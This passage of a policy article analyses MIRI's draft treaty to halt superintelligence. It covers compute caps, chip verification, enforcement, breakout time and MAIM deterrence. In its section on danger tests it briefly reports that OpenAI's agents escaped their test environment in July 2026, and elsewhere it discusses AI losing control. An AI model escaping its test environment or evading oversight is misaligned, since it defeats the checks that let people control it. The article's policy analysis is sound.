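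MIRI adds that the duties would still apply to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue banned work would risk arrest. The proposed agreement would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for other states to hire.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend them only as necessary. They expect the restrictions to burden few people. By their estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the main chip companies, though most of them do no restricted research.

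The closest US precedent for a ban on publishing algorithms is a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the First Amendment. It might have ruled in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same question for far more people.

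### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto the technical body's actions. The council could invite other countries to its discussions or admit them as members. Non-members would have no vote, even on amendments that bound them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but a less exclusive council of fifteen countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, other countries would elect the remaining ten, and most decisions would need only a majority. It is easier to imagine Washington and Beijing signing the later draft, since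 neither could be outvoted, but that draft is a worse deal for everyone else.

The double veto could also weaken the cap. If the two governments deadlocked while algorithms kept improving, the cap would stay at 10²⁴ and allow stronger models every year. The head of the technical body could lower the cap in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed to keep the change.

Critics worry that governments would abuse their control over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give unrivalled power to between one and ten people at a private company. They propose narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. Their argument is slightly at odds with MIRI's doubt that anyone could make a superintelligence obey. If MIRI is right, the main danger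 of the present course is extinction rather than tyranny. The danger of extinction is still a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but readers who think extinction unlikely will need more than a short list of safeguards.

### When the ban would start and end

MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole draft at once, and outlines six stages as one possible route:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
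2. They open secure channels between officials, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other in confidence once a year, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

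The incident channel that the US and China announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. The first four stages could take years, and of these only the fourth limits training. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process.

The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. They would also want a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. The draft doesn't include these conditions and only requires a review conference every three years. Any change needs both governments' consent, so either could keep the ban in force even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

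A ban lasting decades would also deprive people of benefits that only a stronger general model could provide, perhaps including the cures that Amodei expects. The draft would let people keep today's models and build new narrow ones, which would preserve much of AI's current usefulness.

Having AI do the alignment research might shorten the halt. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. They concede that such a plan might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. They also concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want the option of a longer one in case it doesn't. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore narrower than it first appears, since a government could begin the same agreement without committing to a pause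 lasting decades.

### Other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a shorter draft treaty with the same 10²⁴ limit. Staff at ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, wrote a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 open letter, asked governments to agree on things AI must never do. Other proposals would halt training only after a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, or would move frontier development into a joint international project.

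| Design | What it forbids | Who joins | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | The US and China, then others | At the fourth of six stages |
| Miotti | Building, owning or using models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Any state | 60 days after the second ratification |
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that people cannot control | Individual countries, then international institutions | Immediately, through national measures |
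| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours | All governments, ideally | On agreement, with a target of the end of 2026 |
| Danger test | Further training after a failed test | Whoever accepts the test | When a model fails |
| Joint project | Training above a compute limit outside the project | The project's members | When the project begins |

Miotti's treaty is stricter than MIRI's draft about existing models because it does not exempt them. The 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 would become illegal to own or run. Unlike MIRI's draft, it does not restrict research. Instead, member states would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the cap, and they would be expected to lower it as algorithms improve. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, even without the United States or China, but it would bind only the countries that ratified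 it. The treaty also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train with shorter numbers, so a company could argue that its operations did not count, a gap that MIRI's draft closes.

The first phase of *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would act immediately through their own laws and institutions, and international bodies would then keep rivalry between countries from undoing those measures. Countries would not have to wait for the United States and China to agree, but those that moved first would have no assurance that others would follow. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. An article in *Persuasion* calls for both an American ban and an international agreement, and warns that better algorithms and chips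 could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

Red lines would require less of governments and so might be easier to agree on. But if they banned only certain uses, developers could keep training stronger models. Red lines would prevent superintelligence only if one of them banned building it. By early December 2026, weeks before the letter's deadline, the United States and China had announced talks but no limits.

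A danger test would stop dangerous models and leave harmless large ones alone. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities rather than compute, but they object that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A dangerous model already exists by the time it fails a test, so governments must control how people run it as well as how they train its successors. Testing can also go wrong, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026.

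A joint project, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Miotti and two colleagues proposed in 2023, would end the race between countries while letting development continue. MIRI objects that an international team would know no more about aligning a superintelligence than a company does. Since MIRI would eventually accept a monitored global project, the dispute is mostly about whether to solve alignment before the project begins or during it.

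### What changed in 2026

The draft's compute cap would leave a smaller safety margin if adopted now than when the draft was published. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as the cap allows, and algorithmic progress has historically cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of three each year. By August 2026, a developer could probably have matched DeepSeek-V3 with a training run within the cap. That model was not dangerous in the sense MIRI fears, so the cap may still be low enough.

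A more serious difficulty is that the draft restricts training models much more than running them. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that models had begun to gain ability from more compute at inference, for example by working through a problem at length before answering, which a limit on training does not stop. They judged this gap tolerable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei thought that recursive self-improvement was starting. He has a commercial interest in his company's models seeming capable, but he was arguing for limits on them.

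If he is right, the models that the draft allows to keep running could do some of the research it bans. The draft's plan for enforcing the research limits also depends on few people having the necessary skills. A government can interview 5,000 researchers, but a data centre could run many more copies of a model that does their work. Inspectors would then have to judge what each copy was working on, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

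The abilities of existing models matter for the same reason. By their own argument, an agreement must also control inference once a trained system could cause catastrophic harm just by running. Mythos 5's reported skill at exploiting software flaws may not be enough to cause a catastrophe, but because of it, a rule that lets everyone keep using existing models is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

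The draft contains a stricter option that requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. If applied to inference in 2026, that clause could shut down many of the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve. Governments could go further and destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence requires. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they thought inspectors could monitor their use.

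## How compliance could be checked

An agreement that lets countries keep their AI chips depends on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying. MIRI divides this into three questions: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Governments could start locating chips with sales records and satellites they already have. The best methods for checking how chips are used need equipment that nobody has built yet or that a determined government could probably get around.

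*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper released before peer review, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use hardware inside or beside the chips, and three rely on people. According to the paper, all six could eventually provide real evidence, but the hardware methods need much more research first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under suspicion, which matters a great deal between rivals.

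| Method | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Companies' accounts | Records exist, but no international body collects them |
| Satellite images | None | In use |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Records exist |
| Challenge inspections | Entry to a suspected site | Used in arms control, proposed for AI |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Permanent access to data centres | Used in the nuclear industry, proposed for AI |
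| Slower links between chips | Control over cabling | Proposed, using ordinary equipment |
| Re-running part of a training run | Code, data and saved models | Research protocols |
| Power sensors and network taps | Devices attached to the chips | Mostly proposed |
| Security features in the chip | A chip design both sides trust | Early versions on sale |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Private contact with staff | Usable now |
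| Intelligence gathering | None | In use |

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its memory, and only three companies make that memory. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Each government would update its chip inventory at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would include the factories of Huawei's suppliers if China kept inspectors out.

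In *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten expect production monitoring to remain workable for years because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But this monitoring would miss chips that companies bought before the agreement.

To trace AI chips, inspectors would start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing could reduce the unexplained remainder to around a million. Governments could go further than Epoch AI by demanding the books of chipmakers, server makers and distributors, though smugglers keep few accurate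 records. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China spans a wide range, so inspectors would start with considerable uncertainty.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow a random sample of chips from the factory to destruction, instead of checking every chip. If production records list every chip and a fraction *f* of them is missing, inspectors who ask to see *n* chips at random will discover that at least one is missing with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 percent missing, a sample of 299 gives a 95 percent chance.

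Checking chips against production records is cheap and reveals little about anyone's business, but the records must be complete. A single missing chip may only mean that somebody lost it, so inspectors would need to ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

### Finding undeclared data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove that much heat, usually with cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

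Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts). They caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a site is hidden, they cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. Finding every site above 10 megawatts also doesn't show how often the software raises false alarms, each of which could require an inspection.

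Electricity records are similarly limited. Nearly constant power use day and night distinguishes a data centre from an office, but not from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but for the rest they would need tips from other sources.

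MIRI's plan sets deadlines by cluster size. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the rest, down to sixteen, would take two years. The deadlines for smaller clusters roughly match the time each size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 8-bit training: 12 days for 1,000 chips, 117 days for 100 and two years for sixteen. The two-year deadline is more believable than the one in the draft's own text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above sixteen chips.

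When evidence points to a particular site, a government could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials could watch it and search vehicles leaving. This is one of the most intrusive methods in the draft, which limits it to 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each inspection would also require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other government might treat a veto as evidence of cheating, but it would learn nothing about what was inside the site.

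### If 1 percent went undeclared

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the world total of 20.2 million as a number of chips. It probably means H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China came to about a seventh of the world's compute. On that reading, a hidden 1 percent would be 202,000 H100-equivalents. If each one runs at half its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform about 10²⁰:

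- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.01 × 10²⁰) = 9,900 seconds, or 2.8 hours
- 10²⁶ ÷ (1.01 × 10²⁰) = 990,000 seconds, or 11.5 days

Training in 8-bit numbers would halve both times. The calculation assumes that all the chips work together efficiently. This would be easiest at one site, but such a site would draw about 200 megawatts and be very hard to hide. The table gives the times for smaller stocks under the same assumptions.

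| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 200 MW | 2.8 hours | 11.5 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 231 days | 63 years |

Satellites and power records would be much more useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP than for enforcing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. A thousand-chip site, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the lower limit in about three weeks but would need more than six years to reach the higher one.

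To ensure that a secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP took at least a year, inspectors would have to keep the hidden stock below about 63 H100s, or three in every million H100-equivalents worldwide. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is about 6,300. By the sampling formula, inspectors would have to check about 9,600 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 6,300 were missing, and nearly a million to have the same chance of noticing that 63 were.

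MIRI can reply that its cap is deliberately low. A secret run slightly above 10²⁴ would break the agreement, but MIRI does not expect it to produce anything dangerous with 2025 algorithms. Inspectors would more urgently need to catch much larger runs, or a long series of smaller ones. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still maintained that their proposal would be technically sufficient if adopted immediately.

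However, the stock is growing quickly. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so 1 percent of the total stock at the end of the year would be more than 400,000, which would do the same work in half the time. If inspectors lose track of the same share of chips each year, the number of hidden chips will grow.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or monitor exported chips. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre.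 This could show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore is not in Shanghai, but it could not show which building the chip is in.

Under an agreement, an international agency could run the servers and compare the replies with its register of chips. It would send inspectors when a chip answered from the wrong region or stopped answering, which could replace many routine visits. Scher and colleagues regard tracking by firmware, the basic software built into a device, as a supplement to inspections. Existing chips would need an update, which owners could decline, and a government could probably break the chips' security. The checks would work better against smugglers than against a secret state project, and they would not show what a chip is doing.

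Beijing has reason to see an American tracking requirement as espionage. Chips belonging to Chinese companies would report their location to an American company or agency, while Beijing would receive no reports from American chips. Over time, these reports could help map China's data centres, including any used by its military. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could choose targets using even the data centre declarations required under an agreement, though the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were.

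A chip that accepts location queries might also accept other commands, such as an order to shut down. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. MIRI's draft proposes remote shutdown under the control of a council on which China would have a veto, while the American act would give China no such say.

China might accept location checks more readily if an agreement applied them to both countries' chips, including Huawei's, and let both sides inspect the hardware and code. Baker and colleagues suggest similar precautions for all monitoring equipment. Each side would publish its designs, take apart random samples and limit what the devices could transmit.

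### What the chips are doing

Inspectors stationed permanently at a data centre can count chips, trace cables and confirm that a machine is off. Tamper-evident cameras let a small team monitor a large building. Neither method shows what a running chip is computing, so inspectors would also need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden training.

The simplest way to check compliance may be to limit the links between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does. If inspectors had a data centre replace its fast connections with slow ones, the operator could still serve an existing model to customers but would struggle to train a large new one. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any customer's data.

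Limiting the links between chips inside a data centre would not detect dangerous uses of an existing model. Large models need several closely linked chips to run, so some fast connections would have to stay. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that progress in training across scattered sites complicates verification, and it could also weaken limits on links inside a data centre.

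Inspectors could check a developer's account of a permitted training run by repeating part of the run. The developer would give them the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, using computers they trust, and compare the result with the next copy. The two will usually match only approximately, because small differences in the arithmetic add up. A large discrepancy would suggest that the developer had not trained the model as described.

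Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might fake such records, so inspectors would need further tests. Even genuine records cover only the work the developer chose to declare.

The records would also include some of a company's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where the inspectors' computers could analyse the records without revealing them. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides might share control of such a site. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the inspected side would control the surrounding room and let out only a small amount of information, such as whether a test had passed.

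To find undeclared work on known chips, inspectors need an independent measure of how much computing the chips are doing. Sensors could record power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals, and analysts could compare these with what the declared work should produce. If an operator says its data centre is only answering customers' questions, but the site uses far more power than that requires, inspectors should investigate.

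Such estimates are imprecise, and in a large data centre even a small error leaves room for a lot of training. Suppose, for illustration, that sensors could measure the work of 100,000 H100s to within 5 percent. The uncertainty would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which at half their peak speed could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. Baker and colleagues accept some imprecision because they are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In three months at the same speed, 5,000 H100s would do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times MIRI's cap. So their fairly hopeful conclusion does not show that anyone could enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

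Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, could reveal more than power sensors, but the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware that often comes packaged with the chips. Precise monitoring might also require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or tested against serious attack.

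Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to monitor, for political reasons. The draft would allow more automated checks at these sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That makes the agreement easier to sign, but a rival would probably be most suspicious of these sites.

### Security features inside the chip

A chip's security features could record exactly what code it ran and on what data, which outside sensors can only infer. One such feature, secure boot, stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could produce a signed record of each job, showing, for example, that a particular model was trained on particular data. Inspectors would check the signatures without seeing the data.

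Another feature, Confidential Computing, can help inspectors find out what a model can do. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted tests, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. The inspectors get the test results but not the weights, and the developer does not see the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all introduced or announced forms of Confidential Computing.

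The participants in that pilot were willing, but an agreement would have to withstand a government trying to cheat with chips it holds. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips are secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

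In 2024, Onni Aarne and two co-authors estimated that less secure chip features might be ready within months, but that features able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress as of November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. Retrofitting existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. Replacing them with new chips might instead take another four, for a total of six to nine.

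If serious work had begun in November 2025, secure retrofitted chips might have arrived between late 2028 and late 2032. Amodei's slowdown of a year or two could end before then. Until the chips were ready, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres.

### Checking on researchers

Chip monitoring would not detect a researcher who found a more efficient algorithm on a small legal cluster. To enforce the ban on such research, the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted work or now work in related fields, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies would give American regulators some early experience with this kind of auditing.

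Interviews need no new technology. They can expose contradictions between colleagues' accounts or reveal projects that inspectors did not know about. But the draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview, and few people will accuse their government with an official in the room. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help, but they do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

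Whistleblower schemes rely on people who want to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has told inspectors, so that they can recognise false statements. Regular meetings between inspectors and all staff would let employees speak without singling themselves out by requesting a meeting. MIRI's draft would ban retaliation and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It does not offer them money, because governments might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

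Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. With a team of 20, it would be 18 percent. The 94 percent figure is probably too high, because people's decisions are not independent and a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Still, reports could become much less likely if AI systems took over most of the research and teams shrank. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain, such as managers and the staff who maintain the data centres.

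Intelligence agencies could check every part of an agreement without the permission of the country they are monitoring. Their findings are harder to share because publishing the evidence may expose a source. Smaller countries would have to rely largely on the United States and China to catch each other. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people using ordinary computers to try an approach other than deep learning.

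## How violations could be answered

Under MIRI's draft, any member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could sabotage or bomb it without asking permission. Members would normally have to try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. Countries that never joined would face the same threat and would also lose access to new AI chips. These measures could probably stop a small state. But if the United States or China broke the agreement, only the other would have much chance of stopping it quickly.

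### Export controls on countries outside the agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse sales to everyone else. China would be a founding member, so it could buy the Blackwell chips that Congress was preparing to ban in December 2026, provided they went to a data centre open to inspectors. American companies would have to meet the same condition. Export controls would then keep chips out of places where nobody can check for forbidden training, instead of protecting an American lead.

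The United States could reuse much of its existing export control law, such as the rule that covers chips made in Taiwan with American tools. But the new international agency would have to authorise every sale, so a president could no longer offer chips to a non-member as part of a trade deal.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale, even to another member. The United States could keep blocking sales of advanced machines to China, but China could also block the sale of a Dutch machine to a factory in Arizona. Anyone who wants America to stay ahead would find China's veto hard to accept.

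Non-members would also need authorisation to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or better technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. They could still rent AI chips in members' data centres, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used, though Scher and colleagues say members could withdraw this access too. The prospect of buying chips freely would give countries a reason to join.

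Refusing to sell chips works best against countries that cannot make their own, which is nearly all of them. It works slowly, because a country can stockpile chips beforehand and keep using them. A non-member with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days, even if it could not buy any more chips.

### From a complaint to an attack

A member that suspected another of cheating would first complain to that member. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the treaty banning chemical weapons. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling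 before acting alone.

Protective actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these terms, though a government whose data centres have been bombed might still do so.

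The draft justifies such attacks under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, so this requires reading the article very broadly. Members would arguably have accepted that reading by signing, but non-members would not have, so the legal case is weakest against the countries most likely to be targets.

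The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the cap is aimed at superintelligence, so even a company that slightly exceeded the cap through carelessness could give another country grounds to act. The proportionality rule should prevent a strike then, but the attacking country would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines, and it would remain open to attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond any they could readily find in past treaties and would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

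### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after openly abandoning an agreement, to build what the agreement forbids. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so the breakout time could be short. If a country with a million H100-equivalents in monitored data centres expelled the inspectors, its chips would perform 5 × 10²⁰ operations a second at half their peak speed.

| Size of training run | Time with a million H100s |
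|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 33 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 23 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 231 days |

In the five days allowed for answering a complaint, the country could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 200 times the cap. These figures cover only computation, and nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would require. The country might also have to replace the slow cables that inspectors had installed, reassemble its researchers and develop methods the agreement had banned. That could add months, unless it had prepared in secret.

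Scher and colleagues' estimate that breakout would take a decade or more applies only if governments have destroyed both the chips and the industry that makes them. If a country gave up its own chips while others kept making them, it could try to smuggle some in and might break out much sooner.

Sanctions and negotiations have time to work if a violator needs a decade to finish its project, but if it needs only a few weeks, the other members can do little except sabotage the project or attack it. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, it relies much more on the threat of force.

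Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to lengthen the breakout time without destroying the chips. The council could limit annual chip production, so that no country builds up a large surplus. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

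A killswitch could end a breakout within seconds and without killing anyone. But it would have to withstand tampering by a government that controls the building where the chips are kept, and chips secure enough for that are probably years away. Either side could also use it in an unrelated dispute, for example over Taiwan, to shut down the other's AI services.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, argues that great powers would threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. According to the paper, a country with the only superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. The rivals could not trust it not to use that advantage, and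 they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would restrain every country. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack brings devastating retaliation, but MAIM relies on prevention. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this difference to answer critics who say that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. They argue that the fear of losing the project can deter a country even if the saboteur stays anonymous.

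Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that this fear is enough. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Algebra makes this argument more precise. Let *V* be the value of succeeding, *p* the chance that sabotage works and *C* any further loss that sabotage causes. Compared with stopping, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, so the threat deters only if *C* is greater than *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This means *C* must exceed a quarter of *V* if sabotage works 80 percent of the time, and all of *V* if it works half the time.

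A cyberattack that ruins a training run causes little further loss. A missile strike causes more, because it also destroys chips that could have served ordinary customers, and it could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats would be useful even against a determined country, because it would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. They also doubt that any country would race at all costs against such opposition. The first argument is convincing, but it shows only that MAIM could slow a project.

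MAIM also requires governments to know what their rivals are building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear how stable mutual sabotage would be, but that governments could deliberately improve both their view of rivals' projects and their ability to sabotage them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what they are building. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

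Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that MAIM does not currently meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

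They add that vague threats can work too. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI gradually. Amodei already says that recursive self-improvement is starting, and a rival government would struggle to name the day it became intolerable. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cruder measure of danger, but it gives both sides a definite number.

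Frontier AI projects are easy targets at present. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that most labs have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. But an attacker would have to hit many sites. Epoch AI's figures suggest that even the largest American data centre has about a quarter of the computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025. Copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere would also survive an attack on a data centre.

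Delaney says that moving training underground or spreading it across many sites would take the United States time and money, perhaps enough for China to catch up. Better algorithms would gradually make dispersal easier by reducing the number of chips a project needs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary for this reason, and that it will work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that had not understood the threat could cross the line without meaning to.

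Sabotage could also escalate into war. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions runs from cyberattacks through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country. He expects China to start with the mildest actions, which would leave time to negotiate. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself for this danger, and argue that war would be less likely if governments agreed on the steps of escalation instead of improvising them. They may be right, but governments would have to agree before a crisis.

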